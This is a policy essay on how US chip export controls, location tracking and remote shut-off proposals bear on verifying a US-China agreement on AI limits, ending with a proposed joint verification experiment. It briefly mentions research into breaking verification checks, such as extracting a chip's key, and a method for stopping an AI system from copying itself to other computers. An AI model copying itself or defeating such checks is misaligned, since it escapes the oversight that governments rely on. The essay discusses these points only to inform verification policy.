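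However, these tools would need substantial changes to verify an agreement. Enforcing an export control requires showing that a chip is not in China, whereas verifying an agreement would require accounting for chips that are there legitimately and for all of America's chips. China would hardly trust a check that ran on Nvidia's servers, and the United States would have to let foreigners examine its own data centres, which nothing in the current bills requires. The tools are also much better at locating chips than at checking their use. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections and location checks as highly effective but give a low rating to comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business.

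Efforts to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad may do more to help verify an agreement on AI limits than efforts to stop smuggling. Enforcing a rule against such rentals would require cloud companies to record which customers use large clusters and for how long. Auditors could then compare those records with the capacity the companies supplied, much as they would under an agreement.

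Denial could also give the United States something to offer. Goldstein and Salib want it to use the threat of holding China back to win a deal. Baker and colleagues argue that if sellers could verify how customers used exported chips, governments might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies would earn more.

In the earlier example of an equal cap on computing power, China wanted to buy three units before it accepted limits, and America wanted to see compliance before it sold any. America could instead deliver one monitored unit after each successful inspection. If China expelled the inspectors after the first delivery, America would have lost control of one unit instead of three. This doesn't remove the risk, but it makes the dispute over who goes first easier to settle.

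Neither government has publicly tried to make such a trade. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks in September. China's small orders for the H200 suggest that access to American chips is worth less to Beijing than American negotiators might hope, and it will probably be worth even less as Huawei's chips improve.

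### How denial could get in the way

Foreign companies can't count the chips that China makes for itself. A registry built from Nvidia's sales records would have missed the roughly two-fifths of the Chinese AI chip market that Chinese companies supplied in 2025. If American controls have contributed to the growth of China's chip industry, they are also making an agreement harder to verify.

Inspectors could monitor the few factories that produce Chinese-made chips, and ASML and Tokyo Electron know how many machines they have sold to each one. But inspectors would need China's permission to enter, whereas records of Nvidia's chips already exist outside China. If the United States also stops foreign engineers from servicing the machines, fewer outsiders will see inside those factories. So denying China chips probably makes verification easier for the next few years and harder after that. Supporters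 of both policies therefore have a reason to seek an agreement before most of China's chips come from Chinese factories.

The controls also give people good reasons to hide chips. Under an agreement, China would have to declare its smuggled chips, which would reveal to American prosecutors who had bought and sold them. Chinese companies would be foolish to declare the chips without an amnesty, and Congress would be very reluctant to grant one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes that investigators trace the black market, including the workshops that repair smuggled chips.

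Tracking also looks like spying to the people being tracked. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it could sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either, and that adding them would be a gift to hackers.

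No public evidence shows that the H20 contained such functions. But two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. That December, Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional location software for its customers. Beijing's fear of tracking looked more reasonable by the end of the year than it had in July, even if its allegation about the H20 was wrong.

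It is hard to say how much the security scare influenced policy, because it was a convenient justification for something Beijing already had other reasons to do. Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, and the commerce secretary had just insulted its leaders. By the autumn the regulator had again told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

But even if both governments were sincere, they would have trouble agreeing on a remote shut-off for chips. America can't recall chips after selling them, so a shut-off would solve its biggest problem with selling them to China under an agreement. China could not accept a switch that let Washington disable its data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve the use of any monitoring device that can also enforce a rule. They also suggest attaching separate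 monitoring devices that both countries have examined, which China might find easier to trust than functions inside an American chip. Engineers haven't yet built separate devices strong enough for this.

### Does talk of a race slow the work?

AI companies have become more secretive. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges them to resume publishing information about the data, computing power and design behind their models, as they did in the early 2020s. Rivalry with China could explain why they stopped, but so could rivalry with one another, since OpenAI would have reasons to hide its methods from Anthropic even if China had no AI companies.

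Chinese and American scientists have kept working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. China still led in 2022, the last year with complete data, but that was before much of the talk about superintelligence. More recently, Chinese and Western researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into claims that each could check. Race talk hasn't stopped this collaboration, although Beijing's advice to AI experts to avoid the United States and the attacks on Bernie Sanders have probably discouraged it.

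There is more reason to worry about funding. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies signed a letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress, and asking the American government to support an international effort to build them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools, describes the firm's pilot system for rerunning AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures. These projects are small compared with what governments spend on AI itself.

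None of this shows that the race narrative caused the shortage. Governments rarely pay to verify limits they don't want, and the Trump administration has other reasons for not wanting them. But Baker and colleagues cite evidence that fear of falling behind has weakened the demand for rules in both countries. American lobbyists told Congress that strict safety rules would hand the lead to China. Chinese officials retreated from stricter proposals as people in China argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. With fewer rules to verify, governments have less reason to fund verification. The race narrative has probably slowed verification work indirectly in this way, while the export controls it helps to justify have sped up work on verifying where chips are.

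### Safety research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues consider which AI safety research two rivals could do together without regretting it. They identify several dangers:

- The research might make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as safety work and also made chatbots more useful.
- It might help the rival more than one's own country.
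- It might reveal secrets. A good test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon contains knowledge about making one.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in software that both countries use.

They conclude that verification research and common protocols may be among the safest things to share. A better way to count chips or time their replies doesn't make a model more intelligent. Both countries also gain from knowing that the method works, because neither can rely on a check that the other doesn't trust. The main exception is research into breaking the checks. Someone who learns how to extract a chip's key to improve the defences also learns how to cheat, and perhaps how to break into the rival's data centres.

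Governments can also help each other without working together. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, and the United States gained from a safer Soviet arsenal. A method for stopping an AI system from copying itself to other computers might be worth sharing for the same reason. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", which it describes as modest and pragmatic.

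The best precedent for joint work is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The superpowers had agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States hadn't ratified the treaty because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada with their own instruments, and the following month Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The United States enacted its sanctions over Toshiba's sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union in the same month as the Nevada test, which shows that a government can punish companies for selling technology to a rival while its scientists work with that rival on verification.

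An AI version could start with one rack of Nvidia chips and one of Huawei's. Each team would run a secret training job on its own rack, and the other team would try to detect it without seeing the model. The American chips would need an export licence if the experiment took place in China, but the teams could use H20s, which the US government has already agreed to license, or meet in Singapore.
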